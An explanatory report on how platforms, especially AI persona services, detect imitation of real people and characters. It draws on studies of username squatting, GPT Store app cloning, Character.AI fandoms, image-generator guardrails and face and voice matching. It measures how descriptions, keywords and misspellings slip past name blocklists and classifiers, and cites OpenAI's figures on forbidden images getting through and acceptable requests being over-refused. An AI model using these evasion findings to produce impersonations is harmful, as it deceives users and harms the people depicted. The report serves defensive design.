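The label "suspicious" covered any account that shared enough features with the original to cause confusion, even if it had posted little or nothing. Of the 540 suspicious accounts, 343 had little or unrelated activity, 115 only posed as the celebrity, 56 tried to make money or gain followers, and the rest posted political content or news, or harassed celebrities.

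Suspension doesn't prove imitation either. Of the 135 suspended profiles for which the researchers found archived copies, 52 were impersonations, 15 belonged to people with no link to the celebrity, and six were openly fan or parody accounts. X may have suspended the last 21 for reasons unrelated to their names.

### How much a longer list of variants helps

A platform could generate misspellings of each protected name in advance and block them all. Lepipas and colleagues used ten popular accounts to compare three programs that generate misspellings. These included URLCrazy, which was designed for web addresses, and AppCrazy, for mobile apps.

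| Program | Names generated | Active accounts found | Impersonators among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppCrazy | 436 | 293 | 17 |
| URLCrazy | 1,274 | 215 | 10 |
| UsernameCrazy | 96,968 | 6,629 | 88 |

UsernameCrazy found about five times as many impersonators as AppCrazy, but it also matched 23 times as many active accounts. Only 1.3% of its matches were impersonators, compared with 5.8% for AppCrazy. For @taylorswift13, AppCrazy generated 36 names and found two impersonators, while UsernameCrazy generated 5,766 and found five.

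UsernameCrazy doesn't add words, so even the longest list leaves out "taylorswiftbestie".

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, tested the same approach on AI apps, which are chatbots and tools that users build on top of a language model. They used ten popular apps from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT. AppCrazy generated 625 variants of the ten names, and 28 of these matched apps that the researchers judged to be imitations. While searching, they found another 34 imitations that the program had not predicted, so it caught at most 28 of 62, or 45%. The true figure could be lower, because they may have missed some imitations.

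They then built a larger generator that could also add words, symbols and emoji, or change the order of the words. It produced 14,520 names and found 206 candidates. Adding words produced the most matches, 114. But 106 of the 206 candidates were for an app called "Python", which is also the name of a programming language and appears in the titles of many unrelated tools. Another 10,623 of the generated names were variations on the long title of a single app, "Diagrams: Show Me | charts, presentations, code", and none of them matched. They don't report how many of the 34 missed imitations the new generator found, so its recall is unknown.

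The researchers also extended the search to the 1,000 most popular apps, but their totals are hard to interpret. The paper gives both 5,187 and 5,834 as the number of apps with altered names. It gives 2,871 after removing very common names, and 3,509 in its results for six app stores. It doesn't explain how these figures relate, so they support only the conclusion that there were thousands of similar names.

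The count of identical names is more useful. The GPT Store allows duplicates, and 7,119 apps had exactly the same name as one of the top 1,000, which is more than either count of altered names. Many of the duplicates were generic, including 214 apps called "Prompt Engineer", but the result still suggests that people often use the plain name when nothing stops them. An exact-match blocklist could therefore catch many imitations until creators start altering names.

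Xie and colleagues included Character.AI among the six stores, but it supplied only 7,048 of the 785,129 apps. Their test of the top 1,000 names used the GPT Store, the only store with rankings. Their results for Character.AI mainly concern copied text. Of 1,674 personas with instructions at least 50 characters long, 13 had instructions that were at least 95% similar, but not identical, to another app's. A second test, which used embeddings to compare meaning, flagged 50 of 937. It also counted identical texts and excluded long ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A platform could use either method to find a removed persona that someone has republished under a new name, but not to determine whether the original text described a real person.

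### Added words and display names

In *The Imitation Game*, Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) studied imitations of companies. Between May and October 2023, they searched X, Instagram, Telegram and YouTube for 2,847 brand names, both alone and with words such as "help", "support" and "team". They collected 1,310,962 accounts, 92% of them from X. After removing official and verified accounts, likely subsidiaries and accounts whose usernames did not resemble the brand's, they had 349,411 "squatting" accounts.

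About 98% of these had extra words, letters or digits attached to the brand name, and 2.4% had a simple misspelling. Another 1.3% combined the two methods, as in "amaz0n_h3lp_d3sk". All four rules compared earlier for domain names would miss such combinations.

The search method probably inflated the share of imitation accounts with added words in their names. A search for "paypal support" tends to return accounts with those words in their names and may not return misspelled versions. Lepipas and colleagues had the opposite bias, because their software looked for misspellings and added digits but not added words. Neither study shows how common each method is among all imitations.

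The largest group that Acharya and colleagues removed was 927,767 accounts whose usernames did not resemble the brand's. Their example is an account with the display name "amazon tech support" and the username "lead_vocalist701". They called these accounts "low-impact" because they considered them less likely to deceive anyone.

That reasoning doesn't suit personas, because a persona called "Taylor Swift" is an obvious imitation even if its creator's username is "lead_vocalist701". The researchers did not count how many of the removed accounts had imitative display names, and many may have been irrelevant search results. If 10% of the removed accounts imitated a brand, the study left out about 93,000 imitations, and if half did, it left out about 464,000, more than it kept.

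The count of 349,411 could also be too high, because the brands came from a list of popular websites and some have ordinary words as names, including Online, Business, Mail, Ask and Money. The total is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of imitations.

The researchers found direct evidence of fraud for a much smaller group. They sorted recent English-language posts by topic and described the ten most prominent types of scam, such as fake giveaways and fake technical support. One of the ten types was "fan page". Together, the ten types covered at most 18,351 accounts, or about 5% of the total, and fewer if some accounts belonged to more than one type. Other accounts may have run scams in other languages or on less common topics.

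Copied official logos were also less common than the paper's summary suggests. The paper's count is 9,473 accounts, or 2.7%, whereas the summary puts the figure at roughly a third of the deceptive profiles.

Some of the fraud was real. The researchers gave PayPal about 6,000 email addresses and 11,600 payment links from their data. PayPal connected these to more than 22,000 of its accounts and had already restricted over 43% of those accounts, for reasons that included stolen identities and credit card fraud.

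### Checking more than the name

Lepipas and colleagues used their hand-labelled accounts to train SQUAD, a program that separates suspicious accounts from benign ones. It compares an account's username, display name, picture, biography, location and links with the celebrity's. Its other inputs are how much the account posts and whether it follows the celebrity.

In a test on 413 accounts, SQUAD caught 154 of the 162 suspicious ones and wrongly flagged 15 of the 251 benign ones. For suspicious accounts, this means 95% recall and 91% precision. The paper reports an F1 score of 94%, averaged over both classes. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number:

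F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

These are good results, but 39% of the accounts in the test were suspicious. If only 2% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%.

The mistakes show why fan accounts are hard to classify. Nine of the 15 wrongly flagged accounts used a picture similar to the celebrity's, and six of those nine had "fan" or "parody" in their biographies. The researchers reduced false positives by almost 30% by clearing any account with either word, but they designed this rule after looking at these errors, so it may help less with new accounts. Six of the eight suspicious accounts that SQUAD missed had pictures that resembled the celebrity's, but the face-matching software failed to match them.

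The researchers then ran SQUAD on variants of 21 celebrities' usernames. It found 3,295 active accounts, of which 1,137 had a face in the profile picture, and classed 625 of those 1,137 as suspicious. The paper therefore states that 55% of accounts squatting on popular users are malicious, but this percentage leaves out accounts without a face. The 625 are only 19% of all the active accounts. "Malicious" here means the same as "suspicious" in the hand-labelled sample, so it includes accounts that had done nothing harmful.

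The posts from the 625 accounts support a milder description. Of 1,476 posts with links, only 24 had a link that at least one antivirus program flagged. Another 266 posts asked people to follow an account.

In the AI app study, Xie and colleagues inspected 347 of the apps with altered names and classed 65 (18.7%) as malicious. About 57 of these directed users to generate sexual, violent or illegal material, around seven encouraged users to break the store's rules, and one linked to an unknown website. None of these categories covers whether an app misled people about who had made it. A Taylor Swift persona that did none of these things would therefore not count as malicious, even on a platform that forbids imitation.

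### Ordinary people

Lepipas and colleagues also tested SQUAD on 15 randomly chosen people with fewer than 200 followers. There were 159 active accounts with variants of their usernames, and 61 of these had a face in the profile picture. SQUAD flagged none of the 61, and a manual check found only one suspicious account that it had missed, so for most people a similar username is almost always a coincidence.

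A random sample of 15 people is unlikely to include anyone with a determined harasser, though. The way researchers search also affects which victims they find. A study that begins with famous names will find imitations of famous people, even if other people are imitated too. Lepipas and colleagues contrast their results with a 2015 study by Goga, Venkatadri and Gummadi, which looked for pairs of X accounts that portrayed the same person. It found 166 probable impersonators, only three of whom imitated celebrities.

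### How many imitations the networks removed

Acharya and colleagues revisited their 349,411 accounts at the end of the seven-month study. The networks had blocked only 2,489 of them, or 0.71%. The researchers concluded that over 98% of scam accounts remained active and that the networks' defences were ineffective.

This overstates how much the networks missed. Many of the accounts may not have broken any rule, so leaving them online was not always a mistake. The researchers also found the accounts by searching, which normally doesn't return already suspended accounts, so the 0.71% leaves out imitations that the networks removed before the study.

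Looking up usernames directly gives higher figures. Acharya and colleagues generated 900 likely imitations of nine brands' usernames and checked them on X. Of the 404 that existed, X had suspended 48, or 12%. In the celebrity study, X had suspended about 20% of the existing variants by October 2021. Neither percentage measures recall, because the remaining accounts include fans and strangers.

In a smaller check within the brand study, the researchers looked at 50 accounts created on X between 2007 and 2017 and found that X had blocked 13 (26%). The difference from 0.71% is too large to be chance and is hard to explain. The researchers may have inspected these accounts later than the others, but the paper doesn't give a date.

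The blocking rates also provide no evidence that the networks handled one kind of alteration much better than another. They had blocked 0.76% of the accounts with misspelled names, 0.69% of those with added words and 1.26% of those with both. If the networks had used fuzzy matching to catch misspellings, they should have blocked a clearly higher share of the accounts with misspelled names than of those with added words.

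### Conversations with personas of real people

None of these studies measured imitation of real people on a persona platform. Lee and Joseph provide the best available figure. They analysed 2,135,118 English greetings from Character.AI pages they collected between July 2024 and January 2025 to find out how many personas belonged to a fandom, meaning the community around a fictional world, a performer or a sport.

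The researchers first built a list of names. Software picked out the names of people and creative works from the greetings and added each persona's own name. They kept the names that appeared in more than 25 greetings and grouped those that often occurred together. Three language models then assigned the names to fandoms or marked them as ambiguous, and one researcher reviewed the results. The final list linked 6,179 names to more than 500 fandoms.

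Users had 22.3 billion interactions with fandom personas, including 2.2 billion with personas involving real people. K-pop performers accounted for 6.6% of fandom interactions, other celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for 2.4%, and athletes for 1.1%. The K-pop groups BTS and Stray Kids were among the 15 most popular fandoms.

These are counts of conversations, and the study doesn't report how many personas of real people there were. The number could be fairly small, because 1.6% of all personas in the sample accounted for over 80% of interactions. The counts may also include conversations with personas that only mention a real person, such as an invented classmate who takes the user to a BTS concert. They don't measure how many of the personas broke Character.AI's rules or misled anyone.

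In other ways the figure is too low. To avoid false matches, the researchers counted a persona only if it contained a listed name of two or more words, or at least two listed names from the same fandom. A persona called "Cher" with no other names would not qualify. They also required a name to appear in more than 25 greetings, which excluded almost all private individuals, such as someone whose former classmate made a single persona of them.

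The sample covered only about a sixth of Character.AI's 18 million personas, with at most five per user and no private ones. The crawl started from creators featured on the homepage and followed their connections, so it may include too many popular or very active creators, as Lee and Joseph acknowledge. A software fault also lost nearly all of the 193,570 personas with the longest greetings.

### A direct test of name matching

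Most studies of domains and usernames collect their samples by looking for similar names, so they can't measure recall, the share of all imitations that name matching finds. To check their method, Lee and Joseph included personas with no listed name and asked people whether they recognised a fandom.

The greetings were divided into five groups by the names they contained, and 30 were drawn from each. Two annotators then decided whether each of these 150 greetings belonged to a fandom.

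| Listed names in the persona's name or greeting | Share that annotators linked to a fandom |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One name, a single word | 65% |
| One name of two or more words | 100% |
| Two or more names, all single words | 100% |
| Two or more names, at least one with several words | 100% |

Full names and combinations of names were very reliable. In the last three groups, the annotators also agreed with the automated method on the fandom 92% of the time. Single words were much weaker evidence. For example, one of the most popular personas on Character.AI is Ghost, a soldier from the game *Call of Duty*, but another user could give the same name to a character who is a ghost.

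A name list can miss many fandom personas, since 50% of the greetings without a listed name (the table's first row) belonged to a fandom. Together with the study's other figures, this rate allows a rough estimate of precision and recall. Of every 100 greetings in the full dataset, about 54 contained a listed name, and 25.5 of those also met the study's stricter rule. If the table's rates apply to the full dataset, fandom personas made up nearly all of the 25.5, about 18 of the other 28 with a listed name, and 23 of the 46 without one, or about 67 in total.

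| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed name | 82% | 66% |
| A full name, or two names from the same fandom | Nearly 100% | 38% |

The stricter rule made almost no mistakes but missed more than 60% of the fandom personas. The looser rule still missed about a third.

These estimates are uncertain because each group had only 30 greetings. The true share of fandom personas among greetings with no listed name could be from about 33% to 67%. That range alone would put the looser rule's recall between 59% and 74%. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about whether a greeting belonged to a fandom.

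A real blocklist could do better than the study's list if the platform added missing nicknames and rare names and used fuzzy matching to catch misspellings. But it could also do worse, because users might try to get around it. Nobody was doing that in the study, since the researchers compiled their list after users had created the personas. The study doesn't separate personas with rare or misspelled names from those that readers recognised by description, so it can't show which of these improvements would help most.

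Most of the personas were also fictional, and readers may recognise a fictional world more easily than a real person. A greeting that mentions Hogwarts clearly belongs to Harry Potter, even if the character is a new student invented by the user. The annotators would link that persona to the fandom even though it imitates nobody, so the test probably overstates how many imitations of specific characters or people a name list would miss.

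A platform could repeat the test for real people. It would draw a random sample of personas that match nothing on its blocklist, show readers each persona's name, picture, greeting and description, and ask who it depicts. With about 1,000 personas, the margin of error on the share that depict a protected person would be at most three percentage points.

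## Tests of descriptions, faces and voices

A platform has to check more than the name to catch a persona like "The Eras Tour Singer". The best measurements of how well this works come from image generators, which draw pictures from written requests called prompts. Their makers also try to stop users from depicting particular people and characters, and users try leaving out the name. There is less evidence on text personas, and most of it concerns how well a model can imitate someone, not how well a filter can detect the imitation.

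### Drawing characters without naming them

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, asked image generators for 50 well-known fictional characters, such as Batman and Pikachu. Playground v2.5, the model they studied most closely, drew about 30 of the 50 recognisably when the prompt contained the name, and between 21 and 24 when a 60-word description replaced it. Lists of 20 keywords worked slightly better than full descriptions if the researchers chose words that often appeared near the character's name in a large collection of captioned web images.

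These counts are approximate because the researchers used another AI model, GPT-4V, to judge the pictures. It agreed with the majority of six human raters on 82.5% of 200 sampled images.

The researchers then tested two defences on prompts that did contain the character's name. The first was prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's request with a description of a more generic character. The second was a negative prompt, which lists things the image generator should avoid, in this case the character's name and ten closely associated keywords.

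| Defence | Recognisable characters out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Negative prompt | 21 |
| Rewriting | 14 |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4 |

Rewriting tended to fail when the new text kept words strongly associated with the character. Combining rewriting with a negative prompt worked much better, but the negative prompt can include the character's name only if the system has already identified which character the user wants. When the researchers supplied the right name for prompts that contained only a description, the number of recognisable characters fell from 21 to about 10. A persona platform would face the same difficulty, because it can instruct a model not to speak as Taylor Swift only after recognising that the persona is supposed to be her.

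With one random letter replaced in each name, the model drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three replaced it drew only one. A user who misspelled a name to get past a filter would therefore usually have failed to get a picture of the character. Misspellings probably don't block text personas in this way, because a large language model can easily match "Tailor Swift" to Taylor Swift. Newer image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts may also handle misspellings.

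### Why celebrities are harder to describe

A newer study by Sony researchers included real people. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators in March 2026 on 201 subjects, including 46 celebrities. Each subject had nine prompts, three that gave the name and six that described the subject's appearance without it. Averaged over all models and subjects, about 50% of the prompts with names produced a recognisable image of the subject, compared with 27–28% of the descriptions.

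The results for descriptions varied greatly by subject. These are the averages for 60-word descriptions.

| Subject | Recognisable picture | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Comic-book superheroes and villains | 48% | 15% |
| Company logos | 31% | 2% |
| Video game characters | 28% | 8% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 27% | 9% |
| Celebrities | 8% | 6% |

Celebrities were the hardest to reproduce, although the models seldom refused. Hoag and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were too generic, since many actors have short dark hair and a strong jaw, whereas a superhero has a recognizable costume. The descriptions also contained mistakes, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair. Another possible reason is that some developers removed celebrities from the training data or altered the faces their models draw.

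The 8% figure is a poor guide to text personas because the researchers described only people's appearance, while a persona's creator can also use songs, relationships, interviews and places. A list of Taylor Swift's album titles can refer only to her, unlike "tall blonde singer", which could describe thousands of people.

Some models were much stricter about names than about descriptions. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that contained a name, and nearly all of them excluding logos. They refused descriptions between a fifth and a half as often. Filters that relied heavily on a name list would be expected to produce this pattern, but Hoag and colleagues could not see how the filters operated. The same error code could mean that a name was on a list, that a classifier flagged the prompt, or that a later check rejected the finished picture. The models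 also refused prompts about very famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less famous ones, a smaller difference than the researchers expected from lists of well-known names.

Refusal rates for celebrities varied widely between models. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of the short descriptions and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 18%, while none of the other 12 refused more than 9%. Nano Banana refused only 4% of prompts that listed keywords about the same celebrities. Its figures are less certain than the others because it returned a general "unknown" error instead of a specific one for filtered content.

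The automatic judge was also unreliable. On a separate set of 14,809 human-labelled images, it was right 67.7% of the time and had an F1 score of 71.3%. These figures imply that it recognised about 86% of the images that contained the intended subject, but also flagged nearly half of those that did not. Some of those apparent false positives may have been correct, because the image could have contained a different character. The judge must have made such mistakes less often on the celebrity descriptions, where it flagged only about 8% of all attempts, though some of that 8% could still be false positives.

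### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI used to try to block all pictures of public figures. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version of the model sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named, and testers could get pictures of them by using keywords that hinted at them. OpenAI responded by extending its blocklist, making ChatGPT refuse more requests, rewriting prompts to remove names, and checking the finished pictures with a classifier.

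It then tested the new measures with two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which asked for public figures. Before the measures, 2.5% of the resulting pictures contained one, and afterwards none did, though with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The second set came from early users and had seemed likely to produce public figures, often without asking for them directly. About 0.7% of these prompts still produced a public figure, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system blocked 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one.

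This is much better than the results for fictional characters in the 2024 study, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tested its own complete system, which refused nearly two-thirds of the second set. The company did not report how often the same measures blocked harmless requests.

With its new image generator in March 2025, OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures by default. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), people could opt out of being depicted. The generator would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and sexual or hateful pictures of anyone. OpenAI argued that the change would allow educational and satirical uses. According to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about the launch decisions, the company also did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect.

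An opt-out list moves the burden to the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. Even if Taylor Swift opted out, the system would still have to recognise a prompt that described her without naming her, and OpenAI did not explain in the addendum how it would.

The addendum does give some idea of how many more acceptable requests are refused when extra checking is added. In one set of tests covering all of OpenAI's content rules, automatic blocking of prompts and pictures let through 4.5% of forbidden requests and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable ones. When the chat model could also refuse requests, 2.9% of forbidden requests got through and 14.4% of acceptable ones were refused.

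More recent tests compare checks on the prompt with checks on the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden images of many kinds, and 685 of the prompts succeeded. In a separate thinking mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, it produced 464 forbidden images in 6,944 attempts.

| Check | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
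|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 77.2% caught | 47.8% caught |
| Picture only | 87.3% caught | 76.9% caught |
| Both | 96.1% caught | 87.5% caught |

In standard mode, a platform that checked only prompts would have missed 156 of the 685 forbidden images. Checking the images as well reduced this to 27. The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, perhaps because the model had already turned the more obvious requests into harmless images, leaving the subtler ones. These results are a reason for persona platforms to check the avatar and what the persona writes in conversation, as well as the fields the user fills in.

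These figures cover violence, sexual content and other subjects, so they aren't error rates for likeness. OpenAI's newer *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) doesn't give a separate rate for real people either. It groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, satire and attempts to trick the model. About 1.5–1.6% of the test prompts in that category led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen, compared with 2.1% for the previous model. That difference could be due to chance. Under the 2023 rule, an ordinary picture of a celebrity would have counted as a failure, but now it usually would not.

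### Recognising a person from the text

A classifier that reads the whole persona could combine clues from several fields, such as a tour in the greeting and a home town in the description. In Lee and Joseph's study of Character.AI, human readers linked half of the greetings without a listed name to a fandom, so a classifier would often have clues to find.

He and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on 200 short descriptions of fictional characters and 200 ordinary prompts. One prompted a language model to check whether the text resembled any copyrighted character. The other used embeddings to compare the text with a database of character descriptions, and flagged it if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7.

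| Method | Descriptions caught | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 93.7% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings | 91.3% | 4.4% |

Both methods did well in the test, where half the examples were descriptions of protected characters. If 2% of a million new personas on a platform were forbidden imitations, the language model's error rates would give about 18,700 correct flags and 32,500 wrong ones, a precision of 37%. If only 0.2% were imitations, precision would fall to about 5%. A platform could therefore use such a classifier to choose personas for closer inspection, but would wrongly remove many personas if it removed everything the classifier flagged.

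The error rates on real personas could be quite different. Another language model wrote the test descriptions to capture each character's appearance, whereas a persona may contain only a vague greeting. The characters were also very famous, and nobody in the test revised a description after the classifier caught it, as a persona creator could.

Combining this method with a name list should still help. If the name list catches 66% of imitations, the estimate for the looser rule in the Character.AI study, and the classifier catches half of the rest, total recall would be 83%. If the classifier did as well on the remaining personas as on the test descriptions, recall would be about 98%, but that seems optimistic.

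How a platform words its question to a model may affect the answer. When He and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether a picture contained any copyrighted character, it was 82.5% accurate. When they named a particular character, accuracy fell to 69%. Accuracy also fell for two other models. This test used pictures, but it is a reason to ask a model "Whom does this persona depict?" and compare the answer with the list, instead of asking "Is this Taylor Swift?"

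That open question works only for people the model has information about. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Memory to Behavior*, when they built models that imitated six social media influencers and used another language model to grade the imitations. Language models often have little information about obscure people, so the researchers gave the grader notes on each influencer's knowledge, speaking style and typical reactions. Its scores then agreed moderately well with human judgments.

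A persona platform could do the same for a private person, but only if that person supplied the notes. To block a chatbot made by a former classmate, someone might have to tell the platform where they live, who their friends are and how they talk. The platform would then hold a detailed profile of a person who may never have used its service. It would also have to decide how many facts must match, because many people share a school, a job and a home town.

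### How well a model can imitate one person

A classifier might also recognise a real person by their writing style, if a persona wrote exactly like them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who know someone well can recognise them by their writing, using a test called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge exchanges written messages for up to ten minutes with two players. One is the target, a person the judge knows, and the other pretends to be the target. The judge then decides which player is the target.

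In the first study, all the players were human and knew one another. Judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not clearly better than guessing. They mostly relied on word choice, typing habits such as emojis and punctuation, and how organised or sociable the person seemed.

The researchers then built an AI version of the paper's lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI. When the AI competed against a human friend who was also imitating the author, judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Both results are consistent with chance, so the study is too small to establish whether the AI was more convincing than a friend or less convincing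 than the author himself. When asked at the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

The rules made the game harder than recognising a typical persona. The players had to discuss an invented emergency, such as a runaway train, and could not test each other with personal questions. A persona usually announces who it is meant to be or gives obvious biographical clues. The results are more relevant to a persona that copies only someone's way of writing. A moderator who has never met the person has little chance of recognising such a persona if close friends find it difficult.

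Friends noticed that the AI overused the author's emojis, repeated his favourite phrases and rarely disagreed with anyone. A platform could look for exaggerated habits like these, but they may show only that a chatbot is playing a character, which is true of every persona. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and a current one might make fewer of these mistakes.

A user could fit much of this method into an ordinary persona, though without the archive of old messages. The AI's prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and 25,000 of them were old messages selected for each reply. The instructions, personality scores, style notes and autobiography took up the other 6,000 or so. At roughly four characters per token, that is 24,000 characters, within Character.AI's 32,000-character limit for a persona's definition.

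Adding examples of how a person behaves improves the imitation. For one influencer, Peng and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that included retrieved facts, habits and past reactions relevant to the conversation. Average scores across four language models rose from 46 to 59 for speaking style and from 71 to 78 for reacting as the influencer would. The six influencers in the study had an average of 5,554 recorded replies each, far more than most private people have published.

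Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which AI replies failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Most people who talk to a celebrity persona don't know the celebrity personally, so an imitation that would not fool the celebrity's friends could still mislead them.

### How likeness matching works

To compare pictures or voices, a platform first needs samples from each protected person. For a picture, the check then works as follows:

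1. **Find the face.** The program locates the face in the persona's picture and adjusts its size and angle.
2. **Make an embedding.** A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Its developers trained it so that different photographs of the same person give similar lists.
3. **Measure the distance.** The program compares the new embedding with a stored one, usually by the cosine similarity that text embeddings also use.
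4. **Apply a threshold.** A score above the threshold counts as a match.
5. **Search the gallery.** The program repeats the comparison for every stored sample and reports the closest matches.

Voice matching follows the same steps, using a few seconds of speech. Researchers often summarise its accuracy with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

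Most tests of voice matching measure verification, in which a program decides whether a recording comes from one claimed speaker. A persona platform has to search a whole gallery of protected people, which creates many more chances for error. With 10,000 protected people and five photographs of each, a face-matching program would make 50,000 comparisons for every new picture. To flag no more than one innocent picture in 1,000, it would need a false match rate of about one in 50 million per comparison, assuming that errors are independent. Such a strict threshold would miss more true matches, especially in small or unusual pictures.

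The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has found that the best face recognition programs miss the right person in well under 1% of searches with good photographs. It has also found that false matches are much more common for some demographic groups than for others. The best voice recognition systems have equal error rates of around 1% or lower on widely used research recordings.

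NIST mainly tests with photographs of real faces, such as visa and police pictures, while a persona's avatar may be a painting, an anime drawing or a generated picture that only roughly resembles the person. People can recognise a caricature by its hair and clothes, which a face-matching program largely ignores. A photorealistic copy of Taylor Swift should therefore be easier to detect than a cartoon, even if fans recognise both immediately. A close clone of her voice should match a stored sample, but a human impressionist's voice might not, even if listeners knew who was being imitated.

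A general image model can use the hair, clothes and setting as well as the face. The judge in the Sony study did so without a gallery of samples. When it correctly detected a subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time, but the false positives in that test suggest that it also reported familiar characters in many pictures that may not have contained any. A platform could use such a model to suggest a name and then a face matcher to check it, although the face matcher would reject some cartoons that the model had identified correctly.

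Likeness matching can miss personas that imitate private people. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,000 public figures of varying fame. Image generators often reproduced celebrities' faces accurately but invented plausible faces for names they did not recognise. An avatar generated from an obscure person's name will therefore probably look like someone else. Likeness matching would find nothing, even though the persona might still use the person's name and biography. It would be more useful if the user uploaded a real photograph of the person.

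### Who can enrol

A gallery protects only the people in it, so the rules for joining matter as much as the software. YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to members of its Partner Programme in October 2025. Creators submit an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube looks for that face in other people's videos. It warned that the results could include the creator's own genuine footage, which means the system could not always tell whether a video was fake. A persona platform would have the same difficulty with a fan's history quiz that used a picture of Taylor Swift.

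Meta began testing face recognition against celebrity scam adverts in October 2024. When its systems flag an advert showing a public figure as a possible scam, they compare the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. Meta initially enrolled public figures automatically and let them opt out, but in the European Union and Britain it later asked them to opt in.

Meta reduces the number of face searches by checking only adverts that already look suspicious. Suppose a persona platform receives a million innocent personas, and face matching wrongly flags 1% of the pictures it checks. Checking every picture would produce 10,000 false positives. Checking only the 50,000 personas with another warning sign, such as a claim to be a real person, would produce 500, but it would miss any imitation without such a sign.

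OpenAI tried a stricter approach with Sora, its video generator. In March 2026 it described a consent-based system that let users create digital characters from their own appearance and voice, according to Mitchell's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) explains that the company also had tools that searched for matching images and sounds, but used them to trace videos back to Sora.

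Consent is harder to arrange for people who have died. Hart's *OpenAI suspends MLK deepfakes on Sora after ‘disrespectful’ videos* reports that OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made some it called disrespectful, then let the estates and representatives of other historical figures opt out. As with a complaint about a persona, the protection came after the imitations had appeared.

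A persona platform could require consent for every real face and voice instead of keeping a list of people who object. This would cover private individuals who have never heard of the platform. But the platform would then need to decide whether each picture showed a real person, and it can't do that by comparing the picture with a gallery of known faces. A photorealistic avatar that matches nobody in the gallery could be an invented character or the user's former classmate.

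## What happened after names or terms were blocked

A user whose persona fails a check can try another spelling, move to another site, share the persona privately or give up. Persona platforms don't seem to have published figures on how many users do each. Before-and-after evidence is available from three other places that restricted names or terms: the domain name system, Instagram, and Civitai, a site where people share AI image models.

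### Warnings at domain registration

In 2013 ICANN set up the Trademark Clearinghouse, a list of verified trade marks, before it added hundreds of new domain endings such as .club and .xyz. By November 2016 the list had about 33,500 current entries. Each new ending opens with a period of at least 30 days in which only listed trade mark owners can register matching names. Anyone can register after that, but for at least 90 days an applicant whose chosen name matches the list must acknowledge a warning before going on. If the applicant completes the registration, the trade mark owner gets a notice. Unlike an identity blocklist, the Clearinghouse only warns the applicant and does not refuse the name.

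The Clearinghouse uses exact matching. It removes spaces and punctuation or replaces them with hyphens, and spells out or drops "&" and "@". If "Taylor Swift" were on the list, "taylorswift" and "taylor-swift" would trigger the warning, but "tailorswift" and "taylorswiftbestie" would not.

ICANN commissioned the consultancy Analysis Group to write *Independent Review of Trademark Clearinghouse (TMCH) Services* (Liu, Rafert and Seim, 2017). The review counted 1.81 million attempts, between October 2013 and February 2016, to register a domain name that matched a trade mark in the Clearinghouse. Applicants abandoned 93.7% of these attempts and completed about 114,000. Trade mark owners disputed 346 of the completed registrations, or 0.3%.

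The abandonment rate is hard to interpret because the researchers had nothing to compare it with. People often look up a domain name without buying it, even when they see no warning. The researchers asked 54 registrars, the companies that sell domain names, for data on attempts during and after the warning period, but only one supplied any. If 80% of applicants would have dropped out anyway, the warning deterred about 69% of the rest, but if 93% would have, it deterred only about 10%.

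The number of attempts is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues assumed that each time a registrar downloaded a trade mark record, it reflected an attempt to register that name, but registrars can also download records in bulk. The researchers left out two registrars that seemed to do this. With those two included, the abandonment rate was 99%.

Many of the people who gave up may have had no interest in anyone's trade mark. The most downloaded entries were ordinary words and place names, including "smart", "hotel", "love", "cloud" and "london". Cartier and Condé Nast both had "love" on the list, so someone who wanted the word for a dating site would have received a warning about those companies' rights. In CircleID (2015), a lawyer for a domain industry group argued that the warnings were suppressing registrations that infringed nobody's rights. Notes compiled for ICANN also record concern that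 the Clearinghouse accepted design marks, which protect the look of a logo. Listing the text inside a logo can give an ordinary word the same protection as a brand name.

### Did applicants wait or misspell?

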